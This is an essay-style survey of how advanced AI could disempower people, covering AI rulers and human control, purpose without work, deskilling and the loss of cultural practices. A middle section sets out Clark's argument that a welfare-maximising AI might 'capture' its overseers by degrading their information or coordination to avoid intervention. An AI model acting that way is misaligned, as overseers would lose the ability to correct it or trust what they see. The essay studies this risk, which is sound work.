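The historical examples are also less encouraging than they look. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away that leverage. We can therefore learn a fair amount from past strikes about the next few years, but little about a time when nobody needs human labour. It also doesn't help much for one country to hold back if others don't and outcompete it.

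People would have the most leverage early on, when many are angry about losing their jobs and employers still need many other workers. A forecaster should therefore give a smooth loss of power a lower probability than Kulveit and colleagues' account suggests, and include futures in which people resist and sometimes win. Jedlička doesn't offer a way to estimate how likely these futures are, and he accepts that people could lose power gradually for a long time before any revolt.

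### A ruler that might go wrong

One objection to a kind and competent AI ruler is that it might not stay kind or competent, and people without power couldn't correct it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a good government turns bad. If citizens can replace a bad government after four years, with the same risk afterwards, they can expect to spend about two of the next fifty years under bad government. If they can never replace it, they can expect to spend about eleven. An AI could also stay in power longer than any human dictator, because it might never die.

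An AI could also go wrong by keeping the same values. Sahoo points out that a system built with the values of 2026 would still be acting on them in 2050, even if people's moral views had changed. If somebody had built such a system in 1900 with the majority opinions of the time, it might still be keeping women from voting in most of the world.

The same kind of reasoning can favour the AI, because better decisions save lives. Suppose bad health policy causes 10,000 deaths a year in some country, and an AI could prevent all of them. Anyone who values human control only as insurance against a bad ruler should give it up when keeping it leads to more deaths than it prevents.

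However, most of the 10,000 lives may not depend on who has the final say. If ministers take the AI's advice in nine cases out of ten, and all the cases are equally serious, putting the AI in charge saves another 1,000 people a year. A defender of human control still has to explain why keeping it is worth those deaths. One possible answer is that the power to reject advice will matter enormously when the advice is wrong. This answer gets weaker as the AI becomes more reliable, and it fails if the AI never makes mistakes.

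### A ruler that never goes wrong

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection that applies even if rulers make no mistakes. He understands freedom as non-domination, which means that no one has the power to interfere with you at will. The standard example is a slave whose master is so kind that he never gives an order. The slave can do whatever he likes, but only until the master's mood changes. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pettit contrasts being "more or less invulnerable" to such interference with happening to avoid it because the powerful like you.

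Pettit doesn't object to all power. A tax office interferes with people constantly, but it doesn't dominate them if they control the laws it applies. The AI council dominates the town's residents because they have no such control over it.

If an AI were so reliable that it couldn't mistreat the residents even in principle, they arguably wouldn't depend on its moods or goodwill. But other people would still have decided what the AI counts as mistreatment, and if the residents can't revise that decision, they are living on terms that somebody else set.

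Another difficulty for Pettit's view is that any large enough group of neighbours could overpower you if they chose to. Nobody can be entirely free from domination in this sense, so it is better to ask how much of it people are under. A forecaster using the idea would have to compare the power an AI would have over people with the power other people already have over them.

The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny focus on how people stand in relation to one another. Anderson thinks that equals owe each other justifications and have to listen to each other, so that nobody simply gives orders to others without considering their views. Kolodny defends democracy by arguing that when everyone has an equal chance to influence a decision, being bound by it doesn't make anyone another person's inferior. On his view, a resident who voted against the mayor still has to obey the council,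 but this doesn't make her inferior to its members.

This objection applies strongly to the tiny ruling circle in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. It applies much less clearly to an AI that treats everyone alike and takes orders from nobody, because Kolodny's complaint is about being subordinate to another person. Unless AI systems turn out to be persons in the relevant sense, the town's residents have no superior, and they may be more equal than citizens of today's democracies, where rich donors have more influence than others.

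Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, defends human control in a different way. In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, adapted from an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, he attacks what he calls the "silent consensus" that humans will inevitably hand their companies and governments over to machines, or at least that anything else is very hard to imagine. People in the industry seldom state this belief openly. Some who hold it welcome the prospect and others dread it. In the happy version, people become passengers in a very nice car, with no control over where it goes.

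Ball wants humans to remain collectively in charge of the world, in the sense that no other species seriously competes with them for resources, though he grants that there is no "we" who runs it today. He doesn't base this primacy on intelligence. He thinks it is complacent to claim that AI lacks "genuine understanding", since AI systems are already making progress on problems that people had failed to solve for decades or longer.

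Instead, he points out that he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen because his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone confers a right to rule. But it doesn't show that people would be wrong to choose a more intelligent ruler, just as they might well ask a neighbour with better judgement to manage their savings.

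Ball also appeals to the past. Humans built civilisation, discovered morality and law, and wrote the songs, and he thinks each of us is a steward of this inheritance. But a steward's duty is to the thing in their care. Someone who inherits an orchard and knows nothing about trees may serve it best by hiring a person who does. Similarly, if AI would look after civilisation better than we would, stewardship seems to favour handing it over.

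Ball could answer that our stewardship includes joining what the philosopher Michael Oakeshott called "the conversation of mankind", and that you can't hire somebody to take part in a conversation for you. That is plausible, but it makes participation valuable for its own sake, as singing may be for the members of a choir, and the argument then depends little on the inheritance. Ball also concedes that AI systems, which have read nearly the whole written record, are in some sense heirs too.

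*Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, published in the campus magazine The Harvard Salient in response to the lecture, argues that Ball values human activity merely for being human and ignores virtue. Ball does call himself an "unapologetic human chauvinist", but he also says that people have lives that can go better or worse and that they bear the consequences of their own choices. This is a reason beyond species alone to give people a say.

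### The handover in Plan A

These objections are harder to apply to the Plan A scenario than to the town, because in Plan A people keep ordinary politics and hand over only the most dangerous powers. In an idealised version, a perfectly reliable AI would overrule people only to prevent coups and nuclear war.

Defenders of the handover can argue that people chose it, and that delegating a task is a way of using your agency. A patient who lets a surgeon operate on her hasn't been disempowered. Countries also delegate, as when they let an independent central bank set interest rates. But patients can find another surgeon, and parliaments can change the law that governs the bank. This defense is most convincing when people understand what they are handing over and can later judge how it is going. It is weaker for a permanent handover, which also binds later generations who never agreed to it.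 Ball adds that many separate decisions to delegate can each make sense and still lead to a result that nobody chose. Plan A largely avoids this problem because its handover is deliberate.

People would also lose very little under the idealised version. Hardly anyone can start a nuclear war, and the few who can have that power over everybody else. Today, a handful of leaders could have a woman in Chicago killed within the hour. An AI that could only refuse to launch the missiles would have far less power over her than they do. By Pettit's standard she would probably be freer after the handover, and by Kolodny's she would be closer to being the leaders' equal. Ball's argument is also weak here, since humans could still shape nearly everything about their civilisation.

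The appeal to saved lives is also strongest in this case. Advice can't replace authority, because reckless leaders tend to ignore advice. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war is 0.5% a year and that it would kill a billion people. Preventing it would then save an average of five million lives a year, and you would have to value human control extremely highly to turn that down.

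It is hard to build an AI that overrules people only in these cases. For example, a president might suspend parliament and accuse his opponents of plotting a coup, while they accuse him of carrying one out. Each side asks the AI to stop the other. Even if the AI knew exactly what each side had done, the two sides would still disagree about what the constitution allows. Whatever the AI did, it would be settling that disagreement, and nobody could appeal.

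An AI that blocked every armed seizure of power would also block uprisings against tyrants. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the threat of revolt has long restrained governments, including undemocratic ones. If an elected government used its legal powers to abolish elections, the AI would have to either protect that government or start deciding for itself which governments were legitimate. Its role would stay narrow only as long as human institutions kept working. So people would give up little if they could later change the terms of the handover, but a great deal if they couldn't and the AI had to settle more and more of their political disputes.

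### How much would an AI that maximises welfare value human control?

Clark argues that an AI whose only aim was to make human lives go as well as possible would have little reason to leave people in charge, even if its designers had specified human welfare correctly. This is surprising because being in charge might itself be good for people.

The argument concerns an AI that is certain its aim is right and doesn't expect its overseers to catch any mistakes. It therefore sees any intervention by them as a pure loss. The expected loss is the chance that they will intervene multiplied by the damage if they do. Getting rid of humanity would defeat the AI's aim, but the AI could make intervention less likely without making anyone miserable, perhaps by becoming indispensable or by influencing what the overseers hear and believe. Clark calls it "capture" when an AI reduces the chance of intervention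 by degrading the overseers' information, options or ability to coordinate. Capture may be bad for the overseers, but there are very few of them.

Clark gives no worked figures, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 engineers, managers and regulators oversee an AI that serves eight billion people. Even if capture destroyed everything good in the overseers' lives, total human welfare would fall by only one part in eight million. Now suppose the AI puts the chance of an intervention at 1%, and expects that an intervention would cost a tenth of all the welfare it could achieve. The expected loss is 0.1% of that welfare. If capture would remove half of the expected loss, the gain is one part in 2,000, or 4,000 times the cost. (This treats the welfare that the AI could achieve as equal to the population's total welfare. Clark makes the same assumption and admits that there is no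 evidence for it.)

Capture also takes effort, and an AI that tried it might provoke the intervention it was trying to avoid. Clark accepts that the AI has no reason to try when the effort and risk outweigh the gain. But the AI would then be holding back because the attempt was risky, with hardly any regard for what people could lose.

How much people lose from capture depends on what makes a life good. If only pleasure and pain count, people who never notice the capture lose nothing. If autonomy counts too, but capture harms only the overseers' autonomy, the loss is as small as in the example. The result changes if living under a power they can't hold to account is bad for everyone, as Nussbaum's list of capabilities and Pettit's theory of freedom both imply. If each of the eight billion people lost 0.1% of their welfare in this way, the total loss would be twice the gain. Designers could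 also forbid capture outright, so that the AI never weighed it against anything. But Clark warns that an aim covering everyone's control over the AI is hard to measure, and that AI systems tend to lose such aims in training.

The weakest premise is that the AI expects nothing useful from its overseers. If it thought they might catch its mistakes, it would have a reason to keep them independent and well informed. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how often AI systems treat their aims as settled, and that nobody has tested whether such systems believe they are free of errors.

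The argument also complicates the idea that people can simply choose to leave things to an AI. Overseers might never intervene because they have watched the AI closely, know they could stop it, and see no need to, which Clark calls trust. They might also never intervene because the AI controls what they see. A forecaster couldn't tell these cases apart by counting interventions. If AI systems eventually do things their overseers can't evaluate, trust in Clark's sense will no longer be possible, even if no AI ever deceives anyone.

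## What do people lose when their effort and judgement are no longer needed?

People can also lose individual agency in private life, even if they keep full control of their government. Today, a retired bus driver who builds a bookcase for his granddaughter gives her something she wouldn't otherwise have, or at least saves the family some money. If a machine could make a better bookcase overnight for almost nothing, he could still build his own, but he would need another reason to do it. He might also ask an AI which design to use, and then whether she would prefer a desk, until few of the decisions were his. In forecasts where hardly anyone has a job, most people would be in the same position in most of what they do.

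### When there is always an easier way

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers the most extreme version of this problem, a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He assumes people have already made AI safe and governed it well, so he can ask what they would do next. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, he contrasts this with the "shallow" utopias of most earlier writers, where people still have problems but handle them better.

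Bostrom thinks losing paid work is only part of the problem. In what he calls shallow redundancy, people have no jobs but still have reasons to exercise, study and look after their homes. He thinks a culture that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could give them enough to live for. In deep redundancy, leisure activities lose their practical point too. Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* mentions two of his examples. Tiny robots could keep your body fit while you slept, and an AI could edit your brain so that you knew a new subject without studying it.

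Even parenting might become redundant. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents could end up "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting", because a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent. This would follow if all that mattered was how the child turned out. But a girl who wants her own father to read to her can't get that from a machine, however well it reads. Bostrom allows for a few such exceptions, including a child's drawing for her parents.

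In an interview for Greenberg's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes a purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. He compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. If you could get any result by asking for it, you would have no practical need for effort, and it is unclear what would give your life its shape.

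Bostrom's first remedy is for people to adopt purposes that nobody needs them to have. A golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole, and could carry it there if she did, but she makes using a club part of her goal. People whose effort is no longer needed could likewise decide to climb a mountain on foot or learn Italian from a book.

Some purposes could also still require a person's own effort. If your sister wants you to write the speech for her wedding yourself, a better one written by an AI won't satisfy her. Bostrom thinks people could even give a friend a purpose by coming to want something that only the friend's own effort could provide. This seems less convincing when they adopt the want just to create the purpose. If your sister wanted the speech only to keep you busy, and you knew it, writing it would feel a lot like playing golf. Bostrom's better examples are things people want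 anyway. He also expects "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors, to matter more to people when nothing urgent distracts them.

Many philosophers would say that people's lives would still lack something if their effort were no longer needed. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in that position can't do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough, and that people would have more opportunity to do so in such a world. He also thinks intense pleasure and beauty could make up for some lost meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these goods against one another, so we can't tell whether the gains would outweigh the loss.

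Agency has several parts, and deep redundancy doesn't remove all of them. The bus driver can still decide to give his granddaughter a bookcase, choose what it should look like, and get it. His choices may affect his life more than they used to, but the result no longer depends on his effort. If he also lets an AI decide what to give her, he stops using his judgement too. That further loss doesn't depend on machines being better at carpentry.

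### Games instead of work

John Danaher, a legal scholar in Ireland, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that automation threatens more than jobs, because it can also block human achievement, monopolise attention, undermine autonomy and turn people into passive recipients of well-being. People might try to keep up by merging with machines, but Danaher doubts that this is practical or as attractive as it sounds. He prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people largely give up competing with machines in the "real" world and turn to games and to worlds sustained by technology.

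He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In golf, for example, players aim to get a ball into a hole, a goal they could describe without mentioning golf. They follow rules that forbid the most efficient means, and they accept those rules because the rules make the game possible.

Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, calls games trivial because winning one doesn't cure anybody or add to human knowledge except by accident. But he accepts that players can form real friendships, develop real skills and feel real disappointment. In the life he recommends, machines do science and relieve poverty, while people spend their time on family, friends and game-like activities.

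One of his arguments is that someone who cares about making things well has a good life, but that economic pressure distorts their craft. A violin maker who has to sell forty instruments a year can't spend an extra week on a scroll, though she could in a world of games. But need can also help a craft. A roofer finds out whether he has done a good job when it rains and a family is underneath. If nobody depends on the roof, he has to find some other standard and care about it as much.

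The philosopher Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement offers a way to test Danaher's proposal. She holds that an achievement must come from a difficult process, and that the person must have brought it about competently rather than by luck. AI can undermine both conditions. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that AI separates intellectual products from the thinking that used to produce them, so someone can have a proof without the reasoning by which a mathematician would have found and understood it. If a student types in a problem and receives a proof, the proof isn't her achievement, even if it is excellent.

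Ownership can also be a matter of degree. In an essay for Social Europe, an academic describes settling into a comfortable arrangement where the AI would carry out tasks and the human would supply the imagination. The chatbot then kept suggesting better framings and connections to other projects. The academic would like to think the same ideas would have come "in due time", but the chatbot usually suggested them first. It also turned a manuscript into a very funny comedy routine. The academic was no less able than before but had less and less to contribute.

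Games do well by these standards. A chess player who wins without help has done something difficult, and has done it herself. So the requirements of difficulty and ownership count against relying on AI in work more than against Danaher's utopia. Games lack importance, however. In an essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Danaher draws on the perfectionist Thomas Hurka's account of why games are valuable. Hurka thinks that succeeding at something difficult is good in itself, but that success at a game is less admirable than success at something equally hard that does great good. A chess champion may have worked as hard as the inventor of a vaccine, but the inventor also saved lives. If Hurka is right, people in Danaher's utopia could still achieve a lot, but they would lose that extra value. Few people invent a vaccine, so for most the loss would be smaller, such as no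 longer being the person who keeps a school's heating working.

### What happened to chess

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. People still play chess, compete and pay to watch. Frey, an Oxford researcher on the future of work, groups chess with running, cooking, making furniture and live performance in *¿La IA traerá abundancia sin sentido?* (2026), an essay on AI and meaning. These are all things that people still do even though machines or factories can produce the same results. Frey thinks that human effort could even become more valuable as its results become less valuable.

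Klowden and Tao recall that people used to regard skill at chess as a good measure of intelligence, but largely stopped once programs could win by searching through possible moves. Chess players also lost their authority, because nobody now needs a grandmaster's judgement to find the best move, though people still admire it. When two grandmasters disagree about a position, they consult a program. They prepare for tournaments by memorising lines that a program has recommended, and organisers check players for hidden devices that could give them a program's moves during a game.

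Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, turned out differently. Its main international federation lets players use programs, and nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw. Players still do some work directing the programs, but the contest between human minds has mostly gone. This fits Suits's definition. Chess over the board remained difficult because players and organisers kept a rule against using programs and could enforce it. People who adopt purposes in a world full of shortcuts would need a similar rule, and they might find it harder to enforce against themselves at home.

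Frey doubts that we can generalise much from chess to other work. He thinks human activities survive when they are social, involve the body and have a tradition of amateurs, but not when their meaning comes only from professional prestige or economic necessity. Chess was always a game, even if some people made a living from it, whereas management accounting was never a game and probably wouldn't attract a paying audience.

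Chess players are also needed for other things. A nurse who plays at a club is still needed on her ward, so her case can't show whether chess could give her whole life a purpose. Retired people may be a better comparison, since many live happily without anyone needing their labour. But their families often need them, and they can look back on a career. The chess example is therefore good evidence that people will keep caring about difficult games, but little evidence about a world where no one needs them for anything.

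### Purpose without a job

The evidence on unemployment bears more directly on this, though researchers have to separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. In the classic study, from the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel examined Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed and left most families without work. Residents had far more free time, yet loans from the village library fell by about half. Many men drifted through the day and had trouble saying what they had done. But the villagers were also very poor, and the study couldn't rule out that hunger and worry caused much of their apathy.

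An experiment with refugees came closer to isolating the effect of work itself. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same amount of cash without work, or neither. The work improved their psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did, a difference that extra income can't explain. When the researchers later offered more work without pay, 66% of those who had been employed were willing to do it. But refugees in a camp have very few other ways to fill their time, and a rich society with good schools, clubs and parks would offer many more.

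Frey also reports that unemployment harms mental health even when people's income is fully replaced. He thinks work gives people structure, status, a sense of belonging and a feeling of contributing, which governments can't redistribute as easily as money. But some of the harm may come from being unemployed while nearly everyone else has a job. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. These people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no work. If much of the harm comes from the stigma of being unemployed, that harm should shrink in a society where only 8% of people have jobs, as in the Plan A scenario, but people might still lack structure and a feeling of contributing.

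Frey cites another finding from Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, who compared countries and found that life satisfaction rises with income but reported meaning and purpose don't. Forecasters therefore have little support for predicting that economic growth alone will greatly increase purpose. But the finding doesn't show that growth reduces purpose, or that purpose comes from work. Poorer countries also tend to be more religious and to have larger families, which could raise people's sense of purpose while low incomes reduce their satisfaction. Frey also mentions Sweden, which has high life satisfaction and a strong welfare state, but where younger adults find less meaning in life than older ones. Most Swedes have jobs, so something other than losing work must be responsible there.

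### Skills people stop using

People who let AI do something for them may become worse at doing it themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths that can turn into cancer. The share of patients in whom experienced doctors found at least one such growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the fall.

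In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming tool they hadn't used before, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a test immediately afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. The AI group also hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. Within that group, engineers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better on the test than those who just had it write the code. The study was small and covered a single session, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

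Losing a skill may not reduce someone's agency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can't navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation, so they still know where they are and go where they want. Sharma and colleagues think losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, recognise what matters to them, or act on it. By this standard, a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths hasn't lost much agency as long as the AI is working. But she is less able to notice when it is wrong, so she has less basis for deciding whether to trust it.

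### Whose judgement is it?

The same researchers, two of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a man cares about a local forest and asks an AI to write his comment on a plan to clear it. If the AI misleads him about which species live there, his beliefs are inaccurate. If it pressures him into putting jobs first, the value judgement isn't really his. If it writes a comment that misstates his position and he sends it, his action doesn't fit his values.

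Researchers can't usually see a person's values in a chat, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones.

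The AI had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, for example by confirming that the user was the target of a conspiracy. Severe cases involving value judgements or actions were even rarer. However, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common when people talked about their own lives. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about society and culture or about health. In software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. Some users asked dozens of times what to say to a romantic partner, were told exactly what to write and when to send it, and apparently sent it unchanged. A few came back to say they regretted it and that "it wasn't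 me". Signs that people had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, since most people who regret taking advice don't return to the same conversation to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, but above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This may be because people often notice that a message didn't sound like them but don't notice that they have been misled.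 Moderate or severe potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

The higher approval doesn't show that people are happy to lose their agency. Somebody who asks "what should I do?" may prefer getting an answer over getting a list of questions, and might have good reasons for disliking a vague reply. Sharma and colleagues say that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Companies that train AI on users' approval still have reason to worry, because approval isn't a reliable sign of whether people are judging for themselves. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer, and found that choosing answers by its scores barely changed the rate of disempowering ones.

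The definition also leaves out the loss that worries Bostrom. Suppose a woman has an AI that is always accurate and understands her values perfectly. It chooses her job, flat and holidays, and she would have approved of every choice if she had thought about it. Her beliefs are true and her actions fit her values, so she isn't situationally disempowered. Yet she hardly ever works out what she wants or decides how to get it. Measured rates of situational disempowerment could therefore fall to zero as AI improved, while people used their own judgement less and less.

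### When the work is drudgery

Danaher would say that all this makes work sound better than it is. Much of it is dull, tiring or humiliating, and most people do it because they need the money. A warehouse worker whose scanner times every movement makes few decisions at work. If he could live as well without the job, he could decide for himself how to spend about forty more hours a week.

Danaher admits that many people enjoy their jobs, and he doesn't want to call them deluded. He argues that even good jobs belong to a system that is bad for most workers. This system lets employers exercise arbitrary power over people, makes jobs less secure and rewards more unequal, and keeps people thinking about work outside working hours. Answering emails at ten at night may be sensible for each person, but when everybody does it, they all lose their evenings without getting ahead. He adds that people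 free of these pressures could pursue their own idea of a good life, if they got a fair share of what the machines produced.

The argument is strong for the warehouse worker. He would gain time, more choice in how to use it, and freedom from a manager who could dismiss him, though he would also come to depend on whoever paid his income. The argument is weaker for a district nurse who uses her judgement all day on patients who need her. She already has much of what he would gain, and she would lose it if her work were no longer needed.

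Suppose that 60 of 100 workers would leave their jobs if they could keep the income, and the other 40 would stay. Paying everyone an income regardless of work would let the 60 leave without forcing out the 40. Automating every job would also free the 60, but it would take away what the 40 wanted to keep, since they couldn't stay useful even as volunteers if machines did the work better. So the complaint that many jobs are drudgery supports giving people the freedom to refuse work much more than it supports making all human work unnecessary. If the 60 leave, jobs like cleaning offices still have to be done, which is a good reason to automate that kind of work first.

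Danaher thinks it naive to expect automation to stop at unpleasant jobs. Machines that could do most of those jobs could probably also do scientific research and charitable work, which many people find deeply meaningful. Even if machines only helped, they might make these activities so easy that people's contribution hardly mattered. He calls this a paradox, because the technology that would free people from work could also spoil many of the things they hoped to do with their freedom. He therefore turns to games, which people can keep difficult for as long as they like.

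## What is lost when a cultural practice ends or machines take it over?

People could lose a cultural practice even if each of them remained free to carry it on, because a practice depends on other people. A chess player can keep her game difficult by refusing to use a computer, but she still needs an opponent. Languages, choirs and crafts depend on others even more, because somebody has to teach them to the next generation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to displace people from making culture much as it displaces them from jobs, but it isn't obvious what would be lost.

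A cultural practice may change without ending, as chess did when players began preparing with computer programs. It may also end, as when the Eyak language of Alaska lost its last native speaker, Marie Smith Jones, in 2008. In other cases, people stop taking part but the products are still made. Machines now knit many of the Aran jumpers on sale in Ireland, so jumpers remain plentiful while fewer people can make one by hand. Practices that used to differ may also become alike, for example if office workers in Delhi and Denver let the same AI system finish their emails.

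Forecasters who count only one thing can easily confuse the loss of a cultural style with the loss of people's chance to take part. Suppose a country has 1,000 choirs that sing in 50 regional styles. By 2040 it might still have 1,000 choirs but all singing in the same style, so just as many people sing but 49 styles have gone. Or it might have only 50 choirs, one for each style, so every style survives but most of the singers have lost their choir. Counting recorded songs could miss both losses, because the number could go up in either case.

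### What a practice gives people

The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that people need a culture to choose freely. A girl can't decide to become a midwife, a nun or a folk singer unless people around her recognise those roles and she has some idea of why anyone would want them. By "a culture" Kymlicka means a whole society with its own language, schools and institutions, and he thinks most people find it very hard to move from one to another. If a minority's culture collapses, its members lose the roles and shared understanding their plans depended on.

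Kymlicka distinguishes between whether a culture exists and what it is like at a given time. In the 1960s many people in Quebec stopped going to church and made their schools secular, but they still had a French-speaking society in which to decide how to live. On this view, change isn't a loss in itself, and the end of one choir matters little if the singers have plenty of other options. AI might even add to those options, but it can more easily supply songs, such as plainchant, than roles that require other people, such as being a nun in a convent.

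Alasdair MacIntyre's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) applies to single practices. He imagines teaching chess to a clever child who doesn't want to learn, by offering him sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as the child cares only about the sweets, he has every reason to cheat. With luck he will come to enjoy the analysis and imagination that chess requires, and then cheating would defeat his own purpose. MacIntyre calls the sweets an external good, like money or fame, because there are other ways to get them. People can get the internal goods of chess only by playing chess or something very like it, and they need some experience of the game to recognise those goods.

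This explains why having more jumpers may not make up for having fewer knitters. The factory supplies warmth and profits, but only someone who knits can have the satisfaction of getting a difficult pattern right. However, the argument doesn't show that people are worse off overall. Someone who gives up knitting may take up climbing, which has internal goods of its own. MacIntyre gives us reason to think that one kind of good has been lost and that climbing doesn't replace it, but no way to tell which good is better.

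### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping a valuable thing even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen, a Marxist, wasn't defending existing inequalities. He thought that besides valuing a thing for the amount of value in it, people can value it as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to them. For either reason, a parish might reasonably refuse to swap its old choir for a slightly better one.

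A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as "non-absolute", so some improvements would justify replacing the old choir. But Cohen gives no rule for how much better the new choir would have to be, and *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, quotes him asking readers not to expect one. His argument therefore gives forecasters a reason to list the loss but does not help them weigh it against a gain in income.

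Other philosophers accept many of Cohen's cases but explain them differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge actions by their results can count a thing's historical significance as part of its final value. Suppose the old choir's singing is worth 10 and the new choir's 11. If the old choir's two centuries of history are worth another 3, its total is 13, and keeping it is the better result without any special bias toward existing things. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason for keeping things on people's attachments, which are painful to break. That reason would be much weaker once everyone attached to the choir had died, while its historical significance would remain.

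Cohen's premise faces a harder test when people have good reasons to give something up. Suppose the only speakers of a language are 400 people in one valley. Children who grow up speaking only that language will earn about $20,000 a year as adults, and those who grow up speaking the national language about $30,000, a difference of $400,000 over a forty-year career.

The premise gives the parents some reason to keep the language, but probably not enough. It was most plausible when both options were of the same kind, such as two choirs. Here the parents would switch to give their children a better income, and the national language needn't be a better language than the valley's. Keeping the old language would also disadvantage the children before they were old enough to be attached to it, so it would be hard to blame the parents for switching.

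The premise is more convincing if the children can learn both languages. Suppose bilingual teaching for 60 pupils costs the government an extra $2,000 per pupil each year, or $120,000 in total. The children would keep most or all of the extra earnings, and taxpayers would pay a modest sum to preserve something valuable. Cohen's bias is a good reason to pay it, even if the same money could buy a slightly more useful course.

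The parents' choices also don't show how much they value the language. Each family might want it to survive and still switch to another, because one family's decision has little effect on whether it survives. If all of them reason this way, the language dies even though none of them wanted it to.

AI could make this choice much easier. Good machine translation would let the children earn more without giving up their first language, and in the Plan A scenario most people would live on a dividend that doesn't depend on which language they speak. Large material gains would therefore weaken one of the main reasons for abandoning small languages. But children might still gradually stop using the valley's language if the best tutors, games and films were available only in the national one.

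### Practices without successors

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, asks people to imagine that they will live to a normal old age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, nobody dies early, but everyone becomes infertile. Scheffler thinks many of us would lose interest in much of what we now do, including cancer research and writing history, even though our own lives would be no shorter. If so, the value we find in these activities depends partly on other people living after us.

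He also argues, as the political philosopher Alan Patten reports in *Cultural Success*, that someone attached to a project generally wants it to flourish and survive. A conductor who has spent thirty years training young singers loses something if she learns that no child will ever join the choir again. The loss may come well before the choir closes, because the news changes what her past work was for.

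Humanity survives in most forecasts of advanced AI that end well, so the asteroid example is much more extreme than those forecasts. It's also unclear what would count as carrying on the conductor's work. AI systems might sing her hymns perfectly for the next thousand years. That could satisfy her if she cared mainly about the music, but probably not if she cared about people in her village singing together. People also enjoy many activities whose value doesn't depend on what comes later, such as baking a cake that will be gone by the evening.

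Jonathan Lear describes a more radical loss in *Radical Hope* (2006), his book about the Crow, a Native American people in what is now Montana. Crow men had lived by standards of courage that made sense in a life of hunting buffalo and fighting neighbouring tribes. In battle, a warrior might plant a special stick in the ground and refuse to retreat beyond it. By the time the Crow moved onto a reservation in the 1880s, the buffalo had nearly gone and the government had ended fighting between tribes. The Crow chief Plenty Coups later told a white friend that "nothing happened" after the buffalo went away.

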